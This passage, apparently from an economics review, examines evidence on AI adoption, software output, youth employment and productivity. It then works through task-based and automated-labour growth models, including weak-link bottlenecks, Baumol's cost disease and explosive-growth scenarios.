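| US adults, 2025 | Use outside work | about 50% |
| US workers, early 2026 | Any use at work | over 40% |
| US workers, early 2026 | Daily use at work | about 10% |
| US firms, Census Bureau survey | Use by the firm | about 20% |
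| US firms, other surveys | Use by the firm | 58% to 78% |

The range for firms comes from differences in wording, samples and weighting. Weighting alone can produce a gap of this size, because large firms use AI more and most firms are small. Suppose 90 small firms employ a fifth of all workers and 10 large firms employ the rest, and 10% of the small firms and 80% of the large ones use AI. Then 17% of firms use AI, but those firms employ 66% of workers. The Census Bureau figure is the most useful for tracking change, because the survey repeats every two weeks. The figure has risen slowly since the end of 2025, when it was about 18% (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy*).

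The share of workers who use AI every day matters more for productivity, and it is small. Firms also tend to use AI in a few functions, such as IT, marketing and finance, and relatively little in research and development, where it might do most for long-run growth. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), based on a survey of executives at US firms, likewise describes adoption as widespread but shallow. The executives perceived larger productivity gains than the researchers could measure. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this pattern early in a technology's adoption, but so would people who disagree with them, since ChatGPT was released less than four years ago.

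### From code to finished software

Unlike most workers, programmers use AI heavily and leave detailed records of their work, so any increase in output from AI should appear first in software.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for others to check and add to the product. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. The study compared each developer's output before and after they adopted AI, and accounted for general trends by comparing them with colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

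The company came close to doubling its output only in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they began using AI and kept growing with experience, reaching about 1.5 times its earlier level in the most strictly controlled estimate. The additional pull requests were larger than earlier ones, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The gains were concentrated in newer codebases and barely visible in old ones, much as electric motors helped new factories more than those built around a steam engine.

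The extra code needed review, and the load on each reviewer doubled. Automated checks soon covered more pull requests than human reviewers, who increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but developers only reverse changes when someone notices a problem. He and colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable case, and its developers chose when to adopt AI, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

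Pull requests can double without customers receiving twice as much software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the work beyond pull requests, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparisons with people who were using AI privately. The table gives the estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

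| Stage of work | Output as a multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions made available to users) | 1.3 |

The two studies are consistent. The study by He and colleagues measured output only as far as pull requests. Demirer and colleagues find an even larger increase at that stage, 150%, but only a 30% increase in versions released to users.

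Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort the next stage requires. In the formula from the first section, with equal weights on the two inputs and human effort unchanged, doubling the supply of code would raise the next stage's output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The measured gains are larger because agents also do part of the later work, including preparing pull requests. The limit therefore changes when AI takes over another stage, so the estimate describes the tools of 2022 to 2026 and is not a permanent property of software.

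After software is released, people still have to want it. The number of new applications has risen since mid-2025 in most of the four online marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, and has risen sharply in Apple's App Store. But total use of new applications in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of the four, and more applications failed to find even a modest audience. Either the additional applications are poor or users take time to discover them, and the data cannot distinguish the two. The data also exclude software that firms write for their own use, where Narayanan expects the largest change.

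### Employment and the young

Mass job losses would be the clearest evidence against the view that AI is a normal technology, but they had not happened by mid-2026. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up or do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and about 4% in the most exposed group.

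Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people in the exposed occupations therefore had about 19% fewer jobs than if their employment had grown as fast as in the other occupations (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing existing staff. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment held steady or grew where they use it to help with their own work.

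Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they allow for differences in education between occupations, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a weaker pattern. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. The link with automated tasks is probably the strongest evidence that AI plays some part, because a general slump in hiring would not obviously be worse in occupations where AI automates tasks.

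Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that studies with other data and methods have reached varied results. Some agree with theirs. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, reports that other researchers have found similar negative effects on the hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the US and the UK, beginning in 2022.

In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan pointed to occupations that AI was supposed to have damaged by now. About ten years ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be nearly extinct within five years, but their number has grown. Narayanan says employment of translators has stayed roughly stable, although AI translation came close to human quality almost a decade ago. He also denies that AI has replaced software engineers. His explanation is that demand for work grows when it becomes cheaper.

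For software engineers, the payroll data support his claim about total employment, since employment in the most exposed occupations has grown. But totals can hide changes in who gets hired. SIEPR charts two exposed occupations, including customer service, in which employment held steady or grew among older workers but fell among young ones. Headcounts are weak evidence for translators because many are freelancers, who still count as translators even if they get half as many assignments at lower rates. The example of radiologists is more persuasive, but greater demand can raise employment only while part of the job still needs a person.

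### Productivity, and what GDP leaves out

US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, and economists disagree about whether AI has contributed. Imas (2026), in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the official data, concluding that the gains from AI were beginning to appear. Carollo and colleagues think the pickup mostly comes from causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Furman sees a small effect "if you squint".

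The timing favours Carollo and colleagues, and so does a comparison of industries by other Fed economists. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) finds faster productivity growth in industries highly exposed to AI, such as finance and information, but these industries' trends have been fairly consistent over time. If AI were already making a large difference, their lead should have widened.

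The adoption figures also suggest a small effect. If the 10% of workers who use AI every day each became 10% more productive, output per worker in the whole economy would rise by about 1%. Spread over three years, that would add about a third of a percentage point to annual productivity growth, which would be hard to distinguish from the effects of other factors.

GDP mainly counts what people pay for, so it misses most of the value of free services. A person who drafts a will with a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $300 gets the same will and keeps the $300, but GDP no longer includes the lawyer's fee. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the working paper with the 15% growth scenario, leaves household use of AI out of its model for this reason. About half of American adults use AI outside work, so the omission could be important for welfare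 even where it hardly affects measured output.

Changes in quality and price can also distort the data, because statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue. If an accountant uses AI to prepare the same number of tax returns at half the price, revenue halves, and measured output also halves unless the statistics account for the lower price. If the returns also contain fewer errors, that improvement may not be counted either. Soto and colleagues add that AI's contribution can be attributed to the wrong industry, because one industry's AI is an input to another's product.

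Firms also spend time reorganising work and training staff, and accounts often record this investment as a cost. Erik Brynjolfsson and other economists call the resulting pattern a productivity J-curve: measured productivity is too low while firms build these unrecorded assets and too high later, when the assets raise output. The J-curve is a reason to expect weak productivity figures early on, but such figures cannot confirm it, because a technology that never raised productivity would produce them too.

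These gaps could hide a gain of a few tenths of a percentage point a year. They are unlikely to hide the growth in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, where GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI, because much of the extra output would be goods and services that people buy.

### Two readings of the same figures

AI's abilities have changed much faster than any of these economic measures. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, most of which professionals had completed through freelance platforms, in fields including product design, animation, architecture and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the same instructions and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025,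 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for the company's new model, about twice that of the other models in its comparison.

The index does not show that AI can do 41% of remote work, because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking to a client, physical work or results that take time to appear. The final set covers 23 of the 64 kinds of work on the freelance platform Upwork. Each project also comes with complete instructions, so the agent doesn't have to decide what to make. A client who gave every project to the agent would have to identify the 59% that failed, with no professional's version for comparison. But the rise from 2.5% in thirteen months is hard to dismiss, and the ADP data and both studies of programmers end months before the new score.

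AI has improved rapidly, but its effects on employment have been small. Korinek and colleagues suggest that the effects may stay small, or that the economy may be at the very beginning of a much larger change. Their scenarios for 2030 range from a GDP gain of 1.6% to one of 32%, but almost all of the difference appears after 2027. Early data are not enough to tell such paths apart. Suppose AI adds 0.1% to GDP in its first year, and the contribution then either grows by 0.1 percentage points a year or doubles every year. It would be 0.2% in the second year on both paths, and 0.3% or 0.4% in the third.

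| Year | Addition to GDP with steady growth | Addition to GDP with yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 12.8% |

In the third year, the two paths differ by 0.1% of GDP, and statisticians often revise their GDP estimates by more than that. By the fifth year, the difference would be easy to see.

Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a lasting change in employment among exposed workers, productivity gains that accompany the investment, and a widening productivity gap between more and less exposed industries. Any of these would show that AI was affecting the wider economy. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect such effects, but over decades, so how fast they appear is more informative than whether they appear. The employment gap for young workers is one of the few measures with enough history to check this.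 On Brynjolfsson and colleagues' current measure, the gap reached 15% by July 2025, having widened by an average of about 0.47 percentage points a month since ChatGPT's release. By June 2026 it had reached 19%, widening by about 0.36 points a month. This steady change, with no sign of acceleration, modestly favours slow diffusion, although employment responds slowly when employers adjust by hiring fewer people.

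In software, the key measure is the number of releases. As long as people are needed for review and testing, the amount of code should keep multiplying while releases grow slowly. If better agents took over those stages, releases and actual use should begin to catch up.

Freelance work may offer the quickest test. A client who buys a logo or an animation has no factory to rebuild and few rules to follow, so most of the obstacles that slow adoption in large organisations are absent. If agents can complete two fifths of such projects at a lower price, freelancers' earnings from them should fall within a year or two. Steady earnings would strongly support Narayanan and Kapoor, because adoption would be slow even where it faces few obstacles. A rapid fall would suggest that organisations had been the main source of delay. Neither outcome would appear in the ADP study, which covers only full-time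 employees.

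## AI as capital that takes over some tasks

Economists who forecast growth from AI's abilities usually treat AI as capital, like looms and office computers, that takes over some of the work people do. They then estimate how many tasks it takes over, how much that saves, and how much the tasks left to people limit growth. Versions of this model have produced forecasts ranging from less than 1% of extra productivity over a decade to growth of almost 10% a year by 2040.

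### How a task passes from people to machines

In a task model, output requires many tasks, and either labour or capital can do each of them. Firms choose whichever is cheaper. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour and writes three reports in that time, so a report costs $10. A machine that costs $60 an hour and writes four reports costs $15 per report, and the work stays with the person. If a better machine writes eight reports an hour, the cost falls to $7.50 and the firm switches. The firm would also switch to the old machine if wages rose to $50. In general, capital does a task when

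(machine's output per hour) / (worker's output per hour) > (machine's hourly cost) / (hourly wage)

Automation means that more tasks cross this line. Within a task, machines and workers are perfect substitutes. The tasks themselves combine through the formula from the first section, with tasks in place of capital and labour:

Y = [a₁·y₁^ρ + a₂·y₂^ρ + … + aₙ·yₙ^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (e − 1)/e

Each y is the amount of one task, each a is its weight, and e is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When e is below one, the economy needs some of every task, and a large supply of one can't make up for a shortage of another.

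Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, trace the approach to a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which e, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, equals one. Capital's share of income then equals the combined weight of the automated tasks, so further automation would raise both that share and growth, but both were steady in the twentieth century. To explain this, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggested that people may invent new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones, which would keep the automated fraction, growth and the capital share constant.

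When tasks follow one another, choosing the cheaper of AI or a person for each task can raise the total cost. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that firms may do better to give AI a whole chain of steps. Suppose AI can do the first and third steps of a job for $1 each and the second for $6, while a person can do the second for $5. If each handover between AI and a person costs $2, using a person for the second step adds two handovers and brings the total to $11. AI can do all three steps for $8. A small improvement in AI at one step can therefore shift several steps from people to AI at once, which the basic model leaves out.

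### The small-change rule and Acemoglu's estimate

A firm that spends $100, of which $5 goes on translation, saves $1 if translation becomes 20% cheaper. Its costs fall by 1%, which is the 5% share of costs multiplied by the 20% saving. The firm may also rearrange its work to use more translation, but for a small price change the extra gain from doing so is negligible, because the firm had already chosen the cheapest mix it could find. Adding up such savings across the economy gives a version of Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten:

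(gain in TFP) ≈ (share of costs affected) × (average saving on them)

Korinek and colleagues point out that this total depends only on how much costs fall, not on whether AI replaces the worker or helps the worker do the task faster. How workers and the owners of capital divide the gain is a separate question.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used this rule for the best-known low estimate of AI's effects. He started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of the work people do, weighted by wages. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that work within ten years, which leaves 4.6%. On those tasks he expected AI to cut labour costs by 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of the tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4%. The result is

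0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

or a rise in TFP of about 0.66% over the whole decade, less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success.

The arithmetic is sound, but AI has changed a lot since he chose the inputs. The 23% came from research on computer vision, where a firm typically had to pay for a system built for one purpose. Many more uses are profitable when a firm can rent a general model by the task. The 27% came from experiments in which early chatbots helped people with writing and customer service. Agents now complete some whole projects without help, including about two fifths of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and the saving on a task can be much larger when no person has to work on it. The estimate that AI could affect 20% of work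 is also based on the models of 2023. The forecast's caution about how many firms will use AI is its least dated part, since only about 10% of US workers used AI daily in early 2026.

Other economists have put different numbers into the same rule. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his figure. In the middle scenario from Korinek and colleagues, AI affects 30% of the work people do by 2030, firms use it for 40% of that work, and costs fall by 36% where they use it. The rule then gives a TFP gain of about 3%, almost five times Acemoglu's, in a shorter time. These inputs are also assumptions, and Korinek and colleagues assign no probability to them, but they are not extreme.

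The rule becomes unreliable when savings are large, because cost shares change along with costs. Two simple ways of extending it give errors in opposite directions. The table shows an economy in which AI affects tasks that make up half of all costs, with e equal to 0.5. The second column multiplies today's share by the saving. The third applies the rule in many small steps, keeping the share at one half throughout.

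| Saving on the affected tasks | Output, from today's share × saving | Output, with the share fixed at half | Output, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 1.41 | 1.37 |
| 90% | 1.45 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 1.50 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 100% | 1.50 | unlimited | 4 |

The second column is too low because it includes only the resources saved at today's level of production, not the extra production they make possible. The third is too high because the affected tasks make up a smaller share of costs as they get cheaper, so each further saving is worth less. These differences are trivial for Acemoglu's inputs, but the rule is not useful for AI that does half of all work almost for free.

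### What happens when some tasks become free

The last row of the table is a special case that economists can solve exactly. Imagine an economy in which people do all the work. AI then makes some tasks free, and those tasks account for a share s of costs. Call the amount of free tasks F and the amount of remaining tasks R, and measure both so that they start at 1:

Y = [s·F^ρ + (1−s)·R^ρ]^(1/ρ)

With e below one, ρ is negative, so F^ρ shrinks to zero as F grows without limit. What remains is

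Y = (1−s)^(−e/(1−e)) · R

If workers stay in their old jobs, R is still 1. With s and e both equal to 0.5, output doubles and then stops, however good the AI becomes at the tasks it already does. If the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, R rises as well. Those tasks started with a fraction 1−s of the workforce and now have all of it, so R is multiplied by 1/(1−s), and output becomes

Y = (1−s)^(−1/(1−e))

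In the same example, output now rises fourfold and then stops rising. Setting s to one third and e to zero in this formula gives the earlier estimate for software, that instant coding lets a team finish one and a half times as many projects.

| Share of costs that becomes free | e = 0.3, workers stay | e = 0.3, workers move | e = 0.5, workers stay | e = 0.5, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
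| One third | 1.19 | 1.78 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Half | 1.35 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 72 | 20 | 400 |

Jones and Tonetti use the version in which workers stay. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2%, even if e is 0.5. They estimate that cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer, accounts for a third of GDP. Making all of it free would raise GDP by less than a fifth if e is 0.3, the value they prefer.

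These results seem surprisingly small, partly because workers are assumed not to change jobs. If everything that AI freed could move to the remaining tasks, the gain from free cognitive work would be 78%. The difference is much larger when AI takes over most of the economy. With 95% of costs eliminated and e at 0.3, output rises to 3.6 times its old level if workers stay in their jobs and to 72 times if they move. The lower figures may be a fair guide to the first few years, since an accountant can't become an electrician in a month, but the higher ones are more relevant over several decades.

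Jones gives the example of inverting matrices, which computers do very quickly, though people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth cannot speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of these remaining tasks, or weak links. The economy's dependence on each link could also make AI dangerous sooner, since an attacker who uses AI to damage a single one, such as the financial system, can do great harm long before AI can do everything else.

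### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol observed in the 1960s that industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly take up more of it. In agriculture, the standard example, machines made food so cheap that farming's share of GDP fell towards zero, even though people eat more than they used to. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease because services that are hard to improve become relatively expensive. Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

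With a 99% saving, as in one row of the earlier table, the economy uses 18 times as much of the cheap tasks as before, but their share of total spending falls from 50% to 9%. The other 91% goes on tasks whose productivity has not changed. A further 10% saving on the cheap tasks would raise output by only about 1%, whereas the first 10% saving raised it by 5%.

Aghion and colleagues use the cost disease to explain why automation has left growth and the capital share so steady. The capital share rises when machines take over new tasks. As machines become more plentiful, the goods they make get cheaper, and the capital share falls if e, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below one. These effects can balance if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. In one simulation, the economy starts with no automation and gradually approaches full automation.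 Growth stays steady throughout, and the capital share rises from zero and settles at about one third. People end up doing a tiny fraction of the tasks but still receive about two thirds of the income, because their tasks are essential and everything else is cheap.

This is a better account of the twentieth century than Zeira's, and it supports the view that AI could automate a great deal while the economy keeps growing at its usual rate. The balance holds only if automation proceeds at a particular kind of pace, and Aghion and colleagues say that economists don't know enough about how automation happens to predict whether it will. A burst of automation that outpaced the fall in prices would raise both growth and the capital share.

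### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti have tried to measure these forces in the US economy since 1950. Their starting point seems paradoxical. A firm hands a task to a machine as soon as the machine is as cheap as the worker, and at that moment the switch saves nothing. By Hulten's theorem, the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because the machine goes on improving faster than a person would have done. They therefore write

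(TFP growth) = (baseline growth) + (capital share) × (machine improvement − human improvement)

Baseline growth includes gains from people getting better at their own tasks and gains from other sources. In US private business from 1950 to 2023, total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 1.2% a year and the capital share averaged 0.35. Jones and Tonetti estimate that baseline growth was −0.1% a year and that machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. On these estimates, almost all TFP growth came from using machines that improve quickly.

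The baseline figure is the growth that remains after subtracting the effect of machines taking over tasks. Output per worker, adjusted for labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year. Automation raises this measure because it leaves the same workers to concentrate on fewer tasks. With e at 0.3, the measure rises by 1.43% for every 1% of the remaining human tasks that machines take over. Machines took over 1.7% of those tasks a year, which accounts for 2.4 percentage points of growth and leaves a baseline of about −0.1.

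The calculation needs an assumption about which tasks machines take over first. Jones and Tonetti assume that these tasks use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. They base this on Moravec's paradox, which says that machines are often good at work people find hard, such as long calculations, but bad at things people find easy, such as walking and seeing. If this assumption holds, baseline growth is at most −0.1% and the machines' advantage is at least 3.6 points.

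There are no official statistics on the share of tasks that machines do, so Jones and Tonetti estimated it using ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports. For each industry, they asked it to list at least 100 tasks that were essential both in 1950 and today, and that people could in principle do. It then estimated how far machines had taken over each task at ten-year intervals, and they averaged the answers. Because the list of tasks is fixed, new technology counts as a new way of doing an old task. For example, tilling the soil is the same task whether farmers do it by hand, with an ox and plough, or with a tractor guided by satellite. On this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

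Jones and Tonetti calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. At least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared. The machines' tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, and further improvements would have been worth very little. This measure differs from the contribution of switching tasks from people to machines, which is zero in itself. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts the share of past growth due to automation at around half. The amount of growth attributed to automation depends on the measure used, so people who quote one of these figures should say what it measures.

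The findings depend heavily on the AI tool's answers. If machines took over tasks at only half the estimated rate, the upper limit on baseline growth rises from −0.1% to 1.1% a year, and the lower limit on the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. Almost all of the 1.2% growth could then have come from something other than automation. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the queries many times to see how much the answers vary, but someone would have to check a sample of tasks by hand to find out whether the answers are right.

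### From past automation to simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti also run the model forward, letting automation speed up research as well as production. They consider two extremes. In one, machines keep improving as they have in private business as a whole. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people did. For each, they consider three possibilities: machines eventually do every task, machines approach that point without reaching it, or people always do 3% of the tasks.

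If AI continues the general pattern, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with steady growth (19% in the January draft). Whether machines ever take over the last tasks makes almost no difference for the next 75 years. In the long run, growth explodes if they do and otherwise falls towards 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their own work.

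If all machines improve like computers, growth in the model passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Nobody should take that literally, but it marks the point at which nothing in the model limits growth any longer. The simulated economy starts out growing at 4.2% a year, about twice the actual US rate, so by 2026 it is already ahead of the real economy. A real acceleration of this kind would have to start later or be steeper.

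Critics have mostly called the paper too cautious. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, sees economists' emphasis on weak links as the main reason they expect so much less from AI than the people who build it. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) discusses what appears to be a later version of the simulations, in which growth in the fastest case reaches 13% by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, largely from automation arriving sooner than Jones assumes.

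Part of this disagreement is about what fraction of the remaining human tasks machines will take over each year. That fraction averaged 1.7% in private business and 4.2% in the computer industry. Over ten years, machines would take over about 16% of the remaining tasks at the first rate and 34% at the second. Someone who expects AI to take over 90% of them in ten years is assuming a rate of more than 20% a year, about five times that of the computer industry. The faster simulation applies the fastest automation that Jones and Tonetti found in the past to the whole economy, but people who expect AGI soon may expect automation to be faster still.

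### The elasticity and the last human tasks

The case for a low elasticity between tasks is fairly strong. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies in which the elasticity between capital and labour averages about 0.3. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be even lower, because estimates for capital and labour also reflect firms' ability to move tasks from people to machines.

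Computers offer a more direct test, since no other input has become so much cheaper. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses should be spending a growing share of their income on it. In US private business, the share of income going to information technology rose from around 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3.0%. A low elasticity of substitution implies such a decline, and this one accompanied a far larger fall in price than most studies cover.

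Spending on data centres in 2025 and 2026 may reverse the decline in the share. A reversal would mean that automation had begun to outpace falling prices, which is the condition for faster growth in Aghion and colleagues' model. It would not prove that the elasticity is high, because the share also rises when computers take over new tasks.

Korinek and colleagues use an elasticity of 0.5, which goes back to an estimate across three broad groups of occupations, and note that other estimates range from below one to above one. Above one, there is no ceiling on output. Below one, the ceiling still depends heavily on the exact value. If workers stay in their jobs, free cognitive work would raise output by 14% with an elasticity of 0.25 and by 238% with an elasticity of 0.75. The elasticity may also be higher over decades than over a few years, because people can redesign products to avoid an expensive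 task. For example, a shop that lets customers take goods from open shelves needs fewer assistants, although no machine has replaced them.

The tasks that people still do matter as much as the automated ones. Jones and Tonetti list some that seem likely to need people for decades, such as comforting an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Better robots could do the rewiring, but people may want a human for the other two even if a machine could do them. That preference could outlast any technical obstacle, though the tasks it applies to may be a small part of today's economy.

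Needing people for a small share of the work would not keep growth at ordinary rates. If AI eliminated 90% of costs and workers moved to the remaining tasks, output could rise to 27 times its present level before reaching its ceiling, even with e at 0.3. Reaching that level in 20 years would mean growth of about 18% a year. The ceiling is low only while people still do a large part of the work, so bottlenecks support a forecast of slow growth only if automation is also slow or limited. Narayanan and Kapoor forecast both, and their case for slow growth has to depend mainly on the automation forecast.

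Bayesian Investor also suspects that the remaining weak links will mostly be something other than human labour. If electricity or machinery is scarce, an economy can invest in more of it, and the bottleneck lasts as long as construction takes. Investment can't add workers in the same way, so a labour bottleneck lasts longer, but only until companies can build machines that can do the remaining work.

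## AI as labour that can be manufactured

An economy that saves more this year can build more lorries next year, but it can't build more drivers. Diminishing returns to capital come from this difference. If companies could build workers too, as software on chips or as robots, saving would increase labour as well as capital, and the diminishing returns would disappear.

### Growth when saving can add workers

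In the Cobb-Douglas example from the first section, doubling machines and workers together doubled output, but doubling machines alone did not. Once a machine can do everything a worker does, an economy can double both by investing. Output then grows in proportion to the whole stock of capital K, which now includes the artificial workers:

Y = A · K

Here A is the output that one unit of capital yields in a year. Trammell and Korinek interpret it as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. The economy invests a share s of its output, and a share d of its capital wears out, so

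(change in K) = s·Y − d·K = (s·A − d) · K

and both capital and output grow at the rate

g = s·A − d

K does not appear in the growth rate, so growth continues at the same pace however much capital there is, even without technical progress. The pace depends on how much each unit of capital produces. With s = 0.25 and d = 0.05, growth is 3.3% a year if a unit of capital yields a third of a unit of output, and 20% if it yields a whole unit. The technical paper for *GATE* (2025), a growth model from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the world's capital at about $450 trillion and its yearly output at about $105 trillion. A unit of capital therefore yields a little under a quarter of a unit of output today, which would give growth of less than 1% a year. Full automation brings very fast growth only if a unit of capital produces far more than it does now. It could even produce less, because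 some capital would have to replace the people who work alongside today's machines.

In a chapter on the long-run effects of AGI, Restrepo (2025) derives a similar result with compute in place of capital. Once compute can do all economically valuable work, output rises in proportion to compute and labour, and the expansion of compute drives growth.

Growth depends on the saving rate as much as on the yield. If A is 1 and the saving rate falls from 25% to 10%, growth falls from 20% to 5%. Trammell and Korinek think automation could raise or lower the saving rate. People who live on income from capital currently save more than wage earners, but retirees who own capital may prefer to spend it. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) is about whether capital and artificial labour earn enough, and their owners save enough of that income, to pay for further automation.

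### What an artificial worker costs

The yield depends mainly on the cost of an artificial worker. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in their review *Explosive growth from AI automation*, calculated how cheap one would have to be for growth to exceed 30% a year. They used a Cobb-Douglas function with a labour share of 0.7, US figures for capital and workers, and no technical progress. Their condition is that the cost c of an AI system that does one person's work must be at most $150,000 × s^(10/7). In terms of the yield, this means

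A = 0.3 × (150,000 / c)^0.7

The table applies this formula with the same saving and depreciation rates as before.

| Cost of one artificial worker | Yield A | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 (chips, central estimate of the brain's computing power) | 1.50 | 33% |
| $30,000 (twice that) | 0.93 | 18% |
| $115,000 (chips plus a $100,000 robot) | 0.36 | 4% |
| $150,000 (chips, high estimate of the brain's computing power) | 0.30 | 2.5% |

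The central estimate assumes that the brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second and that AI software could match its efficiency. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that explosive growth looks unlikely at their prices if the brain performs ten times as many calculations. They expect the price of computing to keep halving about every two and a half years. Cheaper chips help much less with jobs that require a robot. If chips cost a tenth as much but each AI worker still needed a $100,000 robot, roughly the price of an industrial welding robot, growth would rise only from 4% to about 5%. Robots may also become cheaper as companies build more of them, and many jobs don't need one, but the cost of robots could matter more than any further progress in software.

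Chips also wear out quickly. Epoch assumes that 30% of them need replacing each year, compared with 6.5% of other capital. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, about 70% of capital would be AI workers, so overall depreciation would be about 23% a year. This would reduce growth with $15,000 workers from 33% to 15%. They point out that growth would still be explosive with a saving rate of 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached. At that rate, growth in this example would be about 37%.

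### A workforce that doubles every year

Cunningham starts from the number of artificial workers instead of their cost. He imagines 100 million AI systems, each able to do any task a person can, with robots for physical work. That is about the number of leading AI chips he expects to exist in 2030. He assumes the systems are all in the United States and that their number doubles every year.

With capital unchanged and a labour share of two thirds, doubling the effective workforce raises output by 59% (2^(2/3) ≈ 1.59). Cunningham's draft gives a rise of one third, which is too low. But the workforce doesn't double in the first few years, because the country already has about 165 million human workers.

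| Year | People and AI systems, in millions | Growth of the workforce | Growth of output, capital unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 265 | – | – |
| 1 | 365 | 38% | 24% |
| 2 | 565 | 55% | 34% |
| 3 | 965 | 71% | 43% |
| 4 | 1,765 | 83% | 50% |
| 5 | 3,365 | 91% | 54% |

The assumption that all the systems are in one country makes a large difference. The world has about 3.6 billion workers, so if the systems were spread evenly across the world, the first doubling would add less than 3% to the workforce and less than 2% to output. It would take more than five years for AI systems to outnumber human workers.

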